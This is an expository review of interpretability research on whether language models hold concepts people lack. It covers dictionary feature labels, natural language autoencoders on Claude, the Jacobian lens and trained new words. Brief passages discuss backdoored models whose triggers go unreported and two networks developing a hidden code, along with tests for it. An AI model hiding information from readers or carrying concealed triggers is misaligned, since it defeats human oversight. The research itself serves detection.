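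DECODE's experts and their classifiers considered about half of a dictionary's features well explained. That share may not be even a rough measure of how much of M lies inside H, because a random network, which has no concepts, can also have many well-explained features. Some of a random network's features will have poor labels too, so a poor label in a trained network may not reflect anything the network has learned. To argue that it does, researchers would have to show that the trained network has more poorly labelled features than the random one, or features of a different kind.

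Language may be especially misleading here. Heap and colleagues mention that Karvonen and others used sparse autoencoders on networks that process chess games, and found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues expect concepts in language to be sparse, since a concept such as "serendipitous" appears only rarely, and they expect this sparsity to line up with meaning. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be sparse. If they are right, a meaningful feature in a chess network is less likely than one in a language network to have come straight from the input, which is another reason to look for unfamiliar concepts in games before text.

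### Labels from effects and weights

Activating texts show when a feature is active but not what it does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) proposes two ways to write labels from the feature's effect on the model's output. The first, which takes less compute, uses the table that turns the model's final activations into scores for possible next words, and applies it directly to the feature's direction. The second raises the feature's strength on 32 random texts and records which words become more or less likely. In both cases, an explainer then writes a label from the list of affected words.

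One example is a feature that is active mainly in sentences about competition in business and finance, but makes the model more likely to write about war. Either fact alone would be misleading, but together they suggest that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

To test the labels, the researchers had the model write texts with the feature turned up, and again with each of two random features turned up. A language model acting as judge then had to pick the set of texts that matched the label. For one group of dictionaries for Gemma-2, the judge was right 49 per cent of the time with ordinary labels and 55 to 57 per cent of the time with labels based on the feature's effects, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Ordinary labels did better on a test of which texts activate the feature, and labels that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both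 tests.

The test of activating texts was not very demanding. A language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. "Deceptive promises in conversation" would pass easily for the imagined feature, and "references to coffee" would pass for the feature that responds to "coff".

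A feature's effects can show that its label is incomplete. Suppose that turning up the imagined feature makes words such as "however" more likely in music reviews and legal texts as well as dialogues. A label about promises could not explain that. But the explainer still has to summarise the effects in familiar words, and it starts with a list of words from human writing. If the effect is spread thinly over hundreds of words, the explainer may find no pattern in the 50 most affected, or a misleading one.

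Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used effects to find texts that activate "dead" features, which had seemed never to be active. This could help researchers search for rare concepts, because a network might have a feature for something that does not occur in their collection of texts.

Liu and Deng examined features without using any texts. They used the weights to calculate which words should activate a feature and which words it should make more likely. They counted a feature as semantic if its ten top words had similar spellings, those words had similar internal representations, and the feature's effect was concentrated on a few words. For example, one feature's top words included "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". On average, about a quarter of the features in Gemma-2 passed all three tests.

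This result is more useful for finding word-like features than for counting meaningful ones, and it does not show that three quarters of the features are meaningless. Liu and Deng set their cutoffs so that half the features in one chosen layer would pass each test, and the spelling test counts against concepts whose words are spelled differently. A feature for overturned expectations would probably fail.

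Liu and Deng also calculated how each feature should affect the next layer's attention. Some features should make a position take nearly all its information from a few kinds of places, while others should make a position attract attention from later ones. They removed features of the first kind and compared the resulting change in attention with the change from removing a similar feature without that role. The median ratio of the first change to the second was at least 43 in every test. In Gemma-2, features that failed the word tests generally had a larger role in attention than those that passed.

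An explainer that reads activating texts would probably describe such a feature by a topic the texts happened to share. An accurate description might be "makes the model look back to the start of the list", which is a familiar idea but not a topic. So before treating a feature with no good label as evidence of an unfamiliar concept, researchers need to check whether it just helps move information around inside the model. The weights can provide evidence of this even if nobody can interpret the texts.

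In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a language model to describe a feature's direction when they insert it into the model's own activations.

### Which improvements could reveal an unfamiliar feature

Most of the proposed improvements would fix the coffee label. Karne suggests drawing examples from several languages and flagging features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts. Including weaker activations and harder negative examples would also help. If the scorer had to decide whether the feature was active on "coffin", "tea" and "café", the coffee label would score badly and someone would look for a better one.

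Broader sampling would also show the explainer more of what an unfamiliar feature responds to. Given dialogues, music, law and computer code, it might replace "deceptive promises" with "overturned expectations", but it might equally write "complex or surprising text". Liu and Deng cite work by Juang and others in which giving the explainer more context led to vaguer labels.

Another approach is to generate several labels and keep the one with the highest score, as Choi and others did. This helps if one of the candidates is right. If none is, noisy scores can make a poor label look better than it is. Suppose ten labels all have a true score of 0.70, and random variation has a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten measured scores will be about 0.78 on average. Scoring the chosen label again on new texts would remove this bias, and a large drop would suggest that chance had inflated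 the first score.

Language-model agents could go beyond fixed examples by writing their own tests. An agent that had labelled a feature "coffee" could try "coffin", find that the feature was active, and revise the label. One of DECODE's experts wanted to do this by hand. Karne mentions NeuronScope, a system in which several agents try to explain neurons with more than one meaning. Such agents should be good at catching missed patterns, but they can test only the explanations they generate. If the right one is an unconceived alternative, an agent may keep replacing one familiar label with another indefinitely.

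An agent's failed labels could still be useful. If it has tried 50 reasonable labels and all of them have failed on new texts, people have a better reason to study the feature than a single low score would give them. This only works if the agent is allowed to report that it found no adequate label, and most of the labels described above come from explainers whose task was to supply one.

Labels could also have several parts or state exceptions. PRISM, another system Karne mentions, gives each feature more than one description. For the imagined feature, a label listing dialogues, cadences, legal exceptions and program branches might fit 95 of 100 activating texts and 8 of 100 others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.935. That score would be excellent, but a reader might conclude that the feature was just four topics that the sparse autoencoder had merged.

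Researchers could test these possibilities on new kinds of text, such as a joke whose punchline changes the meaning of its opening. The feature should be inactive on the joke if it is four merged topics, but may be active if it tracks one broader distinction. If it is active, the label's failure to predict this would be more informative than its success on the original four topics. People can think of the joke because they already understand overturned expectations. For a concept they lacked, they would need to search a wide range of texts for activity that the label didn't predict.

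Researchers are most likely to find such a case by scoring features without labels, because nobody has to name the feature first. They can use entropy to check whether a feature responds to more than a few words, and can add interventions, comparisons with other dictionaries, and Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test. Heap and colleagues' random networks provide a baseline for several of these measures.

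These measures can't identify a concept, but researchers could use them with labels to shortlist features that do well on every measure and still have poor label scores after several explainers, fresh samples and repeated scoring. The random networks should contain few such features. When researchers then test whether people can learn a shortlisted feature, the most useful examples would be the activating texts that its best label doesn't cover.

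## Describing a language model's internal states in existing and new words

Each label for a dictionary feature describes one direction, and anything the dictionary leaves out gets no label. Some researchers have instead tried to describe a whole activation in words and measure how much of it the words preserve. Others have tried to add new words to the language that a model shares with its users.

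### From numbers to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applies the first approach to several of Anthropic's Claude models. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor receives only these passages and predicts the original activation. If the prediction is accurate, the passages must have contained the information needed to make it.

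The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

1 − (squared error of the reconstruction / squared error of guessing the average activation)

Both errors are averages over many activations. As an example with one activation, suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8), the average activation is (0.2, 0.4), and the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6). Guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.32 and the reconstruction gives 0.08, so the reconstruction explains 1 − 0.08/0.32 = 0.75 of the variance.

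The researchers first trained both halves of the autoencoder on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and described what a language model was probably "thinking about" at the end of each one. After this stage, the text explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. The researchers then rewarded the verbaliser according to how closely the reconstructor matched the activation, which raised the figure to between 60 and 80 per cent.

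Editing the verbaliser's passages can change what the model does. Given a line of verse about grabbing a carrot, Claude Opus 4.6 usually ends the next line with "rabbit", and the verbaliser's passages for the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the passages to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and shifted Claude's activation along the difference between the two results. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

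The passages can also suggest explanations that nobody had thought of. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbaliser's text referred to Russian long before the answer began, as if Claude had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers therefore looked for, and found, training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the response. This explanation was an unconceived alternative that used only familiar concepts.

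### What the text leaves out

There are several ordinary reasons for the missing 20 to 40 per cent, so it is not necessarily the part of the model's state that has no human description.

One is unfinished training. The score grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 would add about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. The verbaliser's output is also limited to fewer than 500 tokens and sampled partly at random. Even a perfect verbaliser would have difficulty expressing exact quantities. If an activation extends 0.4173 along a direction for formality, "fairly formal" conveys the concept but loses most of the digits.

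Useful information might be missing from the verbaliser's text even when people have the concepts to describe it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives three possible reasons. The activation may not contain the information, describing it may do too little to improve the reconstruction, or the verbaliser may not have learned to report it yet.

A model may also be unable to report something that people could easily understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry about "unverbalizable" information, and give the example of a model with an implanted backdoor, which makes it misbehave when it meets a certain trigger. The model may not be able to say what the trigger is, although other methods can detect it. The trigger could be an ordinary phrase, which people would understand even if the model couldn't report it.

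Bazzani and Mossing found something similar with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They asked it to judge the age group of bloggers, the historical period of book excerpts, and the native language of people who wrote essays in English. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question, Qwen did better when it read a verbaliser's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original document. Its activations evidently contained information that it could not use when asked directly, and ordinary English could express at least some of that information.

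The missing variance could still include machine-only concepts. To look for them, researchers could replace a model's activations with the reconstructions and see which abilities get worse. If the model lost one particular skill, the difference between the original activations and the reconstructions would be worth studying, especially if several separately trained verbalisers left out the same part.

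### Good reconstruction without understanding

The 60 to 80 per cent that the text preserves is also hard to interpret, because the reconstructor may extract information from the text that a person would not. In early experiments without the imitation stage, some verbalisers began to write garbled text while their scores kept rising, as the two networks had in effect developed their own code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train the verbaliser to imitate readable summaries, and then penalise it for moving too far from that style.

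Readable text might still contain a subtler code. For example, the verbaliser could mention the weather whenever some internal variable was high, and a reader would think the remark was only about the weather. To test for this, the researchers kept the meaning of the passages but paraphrased them, shuffled their order, or translated them into French. These changes reduced the score only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. This is fairly good evidence that the score does not depend on hidden signals in the choice or order of words.

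It is weaker evidence about signals in the content, because a faithful French translation of the remark about the weather would still mention the weather. Two other changes did reduce the score substantially: compressing the text to two or three sentences and rewriting it to remove contradictions. The researchers expected this because both changes remove information. But the drop from removing contradictions suggests that the reconstructor gets something from contradictory statements that a sensible reader would discard.

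A verbaliser could also succeed by quoting the text that produced the activation. The reconstructor is a copy of the model's own early layers, so it should compute something very close to the same activation from that text. A reader would learn what the model's input was but nothing about how the model interpreted it. The Claude verbalisers sometimes quote the text, but they can't quote all of it because they were trained on activations from texts longer than their 500-token limit.

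Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, turn this into a general objection. They imagine a description that reads, roughly, "active on words like *sorry* and *unfortunately*, because the model is deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. In that case, the score would stay the same if the second half were removed or replaced with a false claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class. In Pierucci and colleagues' terms, a good score shows that the text designates the activation, but not that the text interprets it.

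There is evidence that inaccurate descriptions help reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual statements about the input and measured the effect on the reconstruction. Deleting true statements did the most harm, but deleting false statements on a related subject did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. This would mislead a reader but still point the reconstructor towards Korean history. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant throughout training.

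These tests covered only statements about the input, which anyone can check against the original text. Statements about what the model is planning or believes are much harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the passages for recurring themes and confirming important conclusions by other means, such as the experiment with the mouse. Šekrst and Geld reply that such experiments show that a word refers to a state that affects the output, but not that the state plays the role the word suggests. Their objection seems too strong for the rhyme, where the edited word predicted what the model would write. It is more persuasive for a description such as "the model believes this is a test", because a state that tracked artificial-looking prompts might respond to the same interventions in the same way.

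Better reconstruction can make the text less useful to people. Bazzani and Mossing trained verbalisers for 500 rounds and found that every measure of usefulness improved during the first 100. After that, the verbalisers got worse at revealing how Qwen solved mathematics problems and when a book was written, even though reconstruction continued to improve. The researchers suggest that details useful to the reconstructor replaced those useful to a reader.

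Rewarding statements that another language model judged to be true made the text considerably more accurate when used in a short final stage of training. Using this reward throughout training made the text vague and hedged.

A verbaliser would probably not fail in an obvious way on a machine-only concept. It would still write fluent English, and might identify the activation well enough by listing the kinds of text that produce it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports word-analogy tests suggesting that these descriptions are compositional, so a verbaliser may be able to describe unusual combinations as well as familiar states. But it would presumably also describe the point halfway between love and Gödel's theorem that Pierucci and colleagues imagined, and the description would not show whether the model ever uses that point.

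### Words a model is disposed to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which internal states a model is ready to put into words, without training another network to describe them. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the activations for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations slightly along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, immediately or later in the text.

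They calculate how a small change to an activation h would change the final activations at the same position and at later ones, and average the result over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The table W that the model normally uses to turn final activations into scores for words then gives the reading:

scores = W · norm(J · h)

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say.

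The average matters because almost any state can lead to almost any word in the right context. Suppose a user asks the model to answer "yes" if a text is about cats. The model's representation of cats then makes it more likely to say "yes". In most other texts, that representation makes the model more likely to mention cats, but not to say "yes". Averaging therefore keeps the connection to "cat" and removes most of the connection to "yes".

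There are more tokens than dimensions in the activations, so a mixture of enough lens directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count only mixtures of a few directions, usually no more than 25, with positive strengths. They call the set of these mixtures the J-space. They chose 25 because roughly that many lens directions were active at once in the middle layers, judging by the point at which adding another helped no more than adding a random direction.

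With this limit, the J-space accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. The figure for natural language autoencoders was 60 to 80 per cent, but an autoencoder uses hundreds of tokens in meaningful order and a large network to interpret them, whereas the lens adds together a couple of dozen single tokens. Pierucci and colleagues see both methods as ways to ask how much of a model's internal organisation language can express. The gap between the two figures shows how much the answer depends on the kind of translation allowed.

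### What the verbalisable part does

The J-space is small but has a large influence on some kinds of reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to think of a spider without mentioning it. The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's strengths along the "spider" and "ant" directions, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this, random swaps produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

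They then tested whether the rest of the activation had the same effect. For 90 such questions, they found a direction for the unspoken concept without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the much larger outside part did so 28 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent when they prevented later layers from writing the new concept back into the J-space.

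The lens directions also seem to have roughly their usual meanings. If Claude's "France" is close to ours, then replacing it with "China" should change the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia, and it did. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 such swaps worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. These swaps are better evidence of a shared concept than a correlation with a label, because the same change has to give the right result in several tasks. It is unclear whether Claude works with numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a way that doesn't match individual number words.

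### Activity outside the J-space

Much of what researchers have found outside the J-space is familiar, although at least 90 per cent of the variance lies there, which may leave room for concepts without names. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with features from sparse autoencoders and found that only a small fraction of the features aligned with it. Most of the others were for low-level syntax and bookkeeping.

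For example, when Claude continues a text whose lines are all about the same length, it has to keep track of how many characters are in the current line. No numbers appeared in the lens during this task, and changing lens directions for the forties into those for the sixties did not affect where Claude broke the line. When the researchers asked how many characters were in a line, numbers did appear in the lens, and the same change moved the answer from 46 to 65. So a model can use a concept as ordinary as line length outside the J-space, with the concept entering the J-space only when the model has to report it.

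Familiar information can also be in both places at once. While Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens. After the researchers replaced it with "French", Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it must have used some other representation of the language for that.

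Something outside the J-space is therefore not necessarily a machine-only concept. Some features that look like bookkeeping may also be unfamiliar concepts, because researchers have to label a feature before they can call it syntactic, and a familiar label may be wrong.

The lens has only one direction per token, so "prompt injection", a hidden instruction planted in a document, appears as "prompt" and "injection", which a reader has to combine. When Claude had read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". The connection between these words is easy to guess. If Claude were using a concept without a name, the lens might show an equally consistent group of words whose connection people couldn't see.

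Gurnee and colleagues have seen lens readings that they cannot make sense of. They do not know whether these come from noise in the averaging, concepts without single-token names, or content that people have failed to recognise, and they have not studied them systematically. It would be useful to try their swaps on these readings. If transplanting a puzzling group of directions from one text to another reliably carried some behaviour with it, noise would be a poor explanation, and the group would be a good candidate for a concept that needs a new word.

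### New words as a shared vocabulary

Hewitt and colleagues argue that researchers should deliberately coin new words. They see interpretability as a problem of two-way communication. People want to tell machines what they mean by a good or safe answer, and to find out what machines are responding to. Groups of people with different concepts often develop a common vocabulary to communicate. Chess players, for example, use words such as "fork" and "pin" instead of describing the position of every piece.

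A successful word has a useful level of abstraction, neither too specific nor too general. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a word for the exact placement of the chairs around somebody's table, which people would almost never need. "Thing" is too general because it applies to nearly everything and so conveys very little. They place a complete account of a network's circuits near the specific extreme and tests of its behaviour alone near the general one. A word for a machine's concept should apply in many situations but still help people predict something about what the machine will do in each.

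It should also be within reach of the people who will use it. The researchers borrow this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. On this view, the chess study's students were grandmasters because AlphaZero's concepts were more likely to be just beyond what they already knew.

One objection to coining new words is that people can always describe a new idea by combining old ones. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept, but say that the descriptions could be long and awkward. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for having words, but if a long description is always available, the concept was never untranslatable, and a new word for it saves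 time without extending what people can think about.

Their other main argument is that an unfamiliar word reminds researchers not to assume that the network's concept is the same as the human one. This reminder is useful whether or not the network's concept turns out to be strange.

### Training a model to use a new word

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. To create a new word, Hewitt and colleagues add one embedding and train it on examples, leaving the rest of the model fixed. If each embedding has 4,000 numbers, training changes only 4,000 of the model's billions of parameters. The model processes prompts without the new word as before, and users can combine the new word with ordinary ones in a sentence.

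Because everything else stays fixed during training, the new word can't give the model a new ability and can only draw on what the model can already do. This makes the method attractive for studying the concepts in M. But a word that works may draw on a combination of several concepts, or it may be an input unlike any real word that happens to push the model in the right direction.

The researchers tried this with two human concepts, using preference data, which consists of pairs of responses in which one is preferable to the other. A word for length let them control how long the model's responses were, and a word for diversity let them get more varied responses. These results show that people can use such words to tell the model what they want, but neither word added anything to H because people already knew what "long" and "varied" meant.

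People came closer to learning something from a third word, "good" with a subscript M, which Hewitt and colleagues use for the model's own notion of a good response in a particular domain. A researcher can ask for responses that are good in this sense and study them, much as the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves. Hewitt and colleagues report that this can help people understand which responses fit that notion. But the notion may just be a different weighting of familiar qualities such as detail or politeness. To show that the word stood for a concept that only machines have, the researchers would need evidence that no such weighting explained which responses it produced.

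### Asking the model what its word means

A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), applies the same training to more concepts, including flattery and incorrect answers. It then has the model explain its new words in ordinary language. After training on incorrect answers, one model described the new word as referring to answers that lacked completeness, coherence or meaning. That is related to being wrong but not the same, because a complete and coherent answer can still be false.

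The researchers test these explanations with what they call plug-in evaluation. They put the explanation into a prompt and check whether it has the same effect as the new word. Suppose a model flatters the user in 8 per cent of its ordinary responses, in 80 per cent when the prompt contains the new word, and in 72 per cent when it contains the explanation instead. The explanation then reproduces 64 of the 72 percentage points that the word added, or about 89 per cent of its effect. If the model had made up a plausible but irrelevant explanation, that explanation would reproduce much less of the effect.

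The plug-in test checks the model's account without requiring anyone to know the right definition in advance. But the test uses the model as the reader, and a person might understand the same explanation differently. The follow-up found some clear cases of this in machine-only synonyms, its term for existing words that affect the model's behaviour much as the new word does, though people see no connection in meaning. An explanation containing such a word could pass the test but be uninformative or misleading to a human reader.

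Machine-only synonyms show that a model can respond to a familiar word in a way people would not expect, but the concept behind the response may still be familiar. If a seemingly unrelated adjective made a model give shorter answers, the association would be strange, but brevity would still be an ordinary concept. The synonyms are also a reason to be careful with natural language autoencoders, because the reconstructor has the same peculiar associations as the model it came from. However, paraphrasing has only a small effect, which suggests that these associations do not account for much of the reconstructor's success.

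The plug-in test also can't show how the model arrived at its explanation. Šekrst and Geld compare such explanations with experiments on choice blindness, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces from photos and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photo. Many did not notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. A model might likewise guess what its new word means from its own use of the word. That would matter little for a definition, because a guess that reproduces the word's effects on new prompts is informative regardless of how the model arrived at it.

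Some evidence suggests that models can directly report on only some of their internal states. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that somebody might have planted a thought in its activations, and planted one while it read the prompt. Claude usually named the concept, such as lightning, when they used its lens direction, but seldom did when they used the part of its representation outside the J-space, even at several times the strength. If a new word worked mainly through activity outside the J-space, the model might obey it well but describe it poorly.

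People can also use a word to control a model without understanding the concept it refers to. A user who types the word for the model's own idea of quality may get better answers without knowing why. Hewitt and colleagues distinguish referring to a concept from understanding it, but they expect a word to make the concept easier to learn, because people can use the word in many sentences and compare the results. For example, a user could ask for a response that is good in the model's sense but not polite, and see what other qualities it has.

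Nobody has yet reported an experiment in which people learned a machine-only concept this way. The demonstrations mostly start from a property that the researchers chose. This experiment would start from a variable that the researchers could not name, such as a dictionary feature that recurs and has specific effects but that no label tried so far fits. The researchers would train a new word to activate the variable and let people use the word in their own prompts. They would then show these people pairs of new responses, one written with the word and one without, and ask which one was written with it. Some of the pairs should come from prompts where the model's own explanation of the word predicts the wrong response, so that people who had learned only the explanation would choose wrongly.
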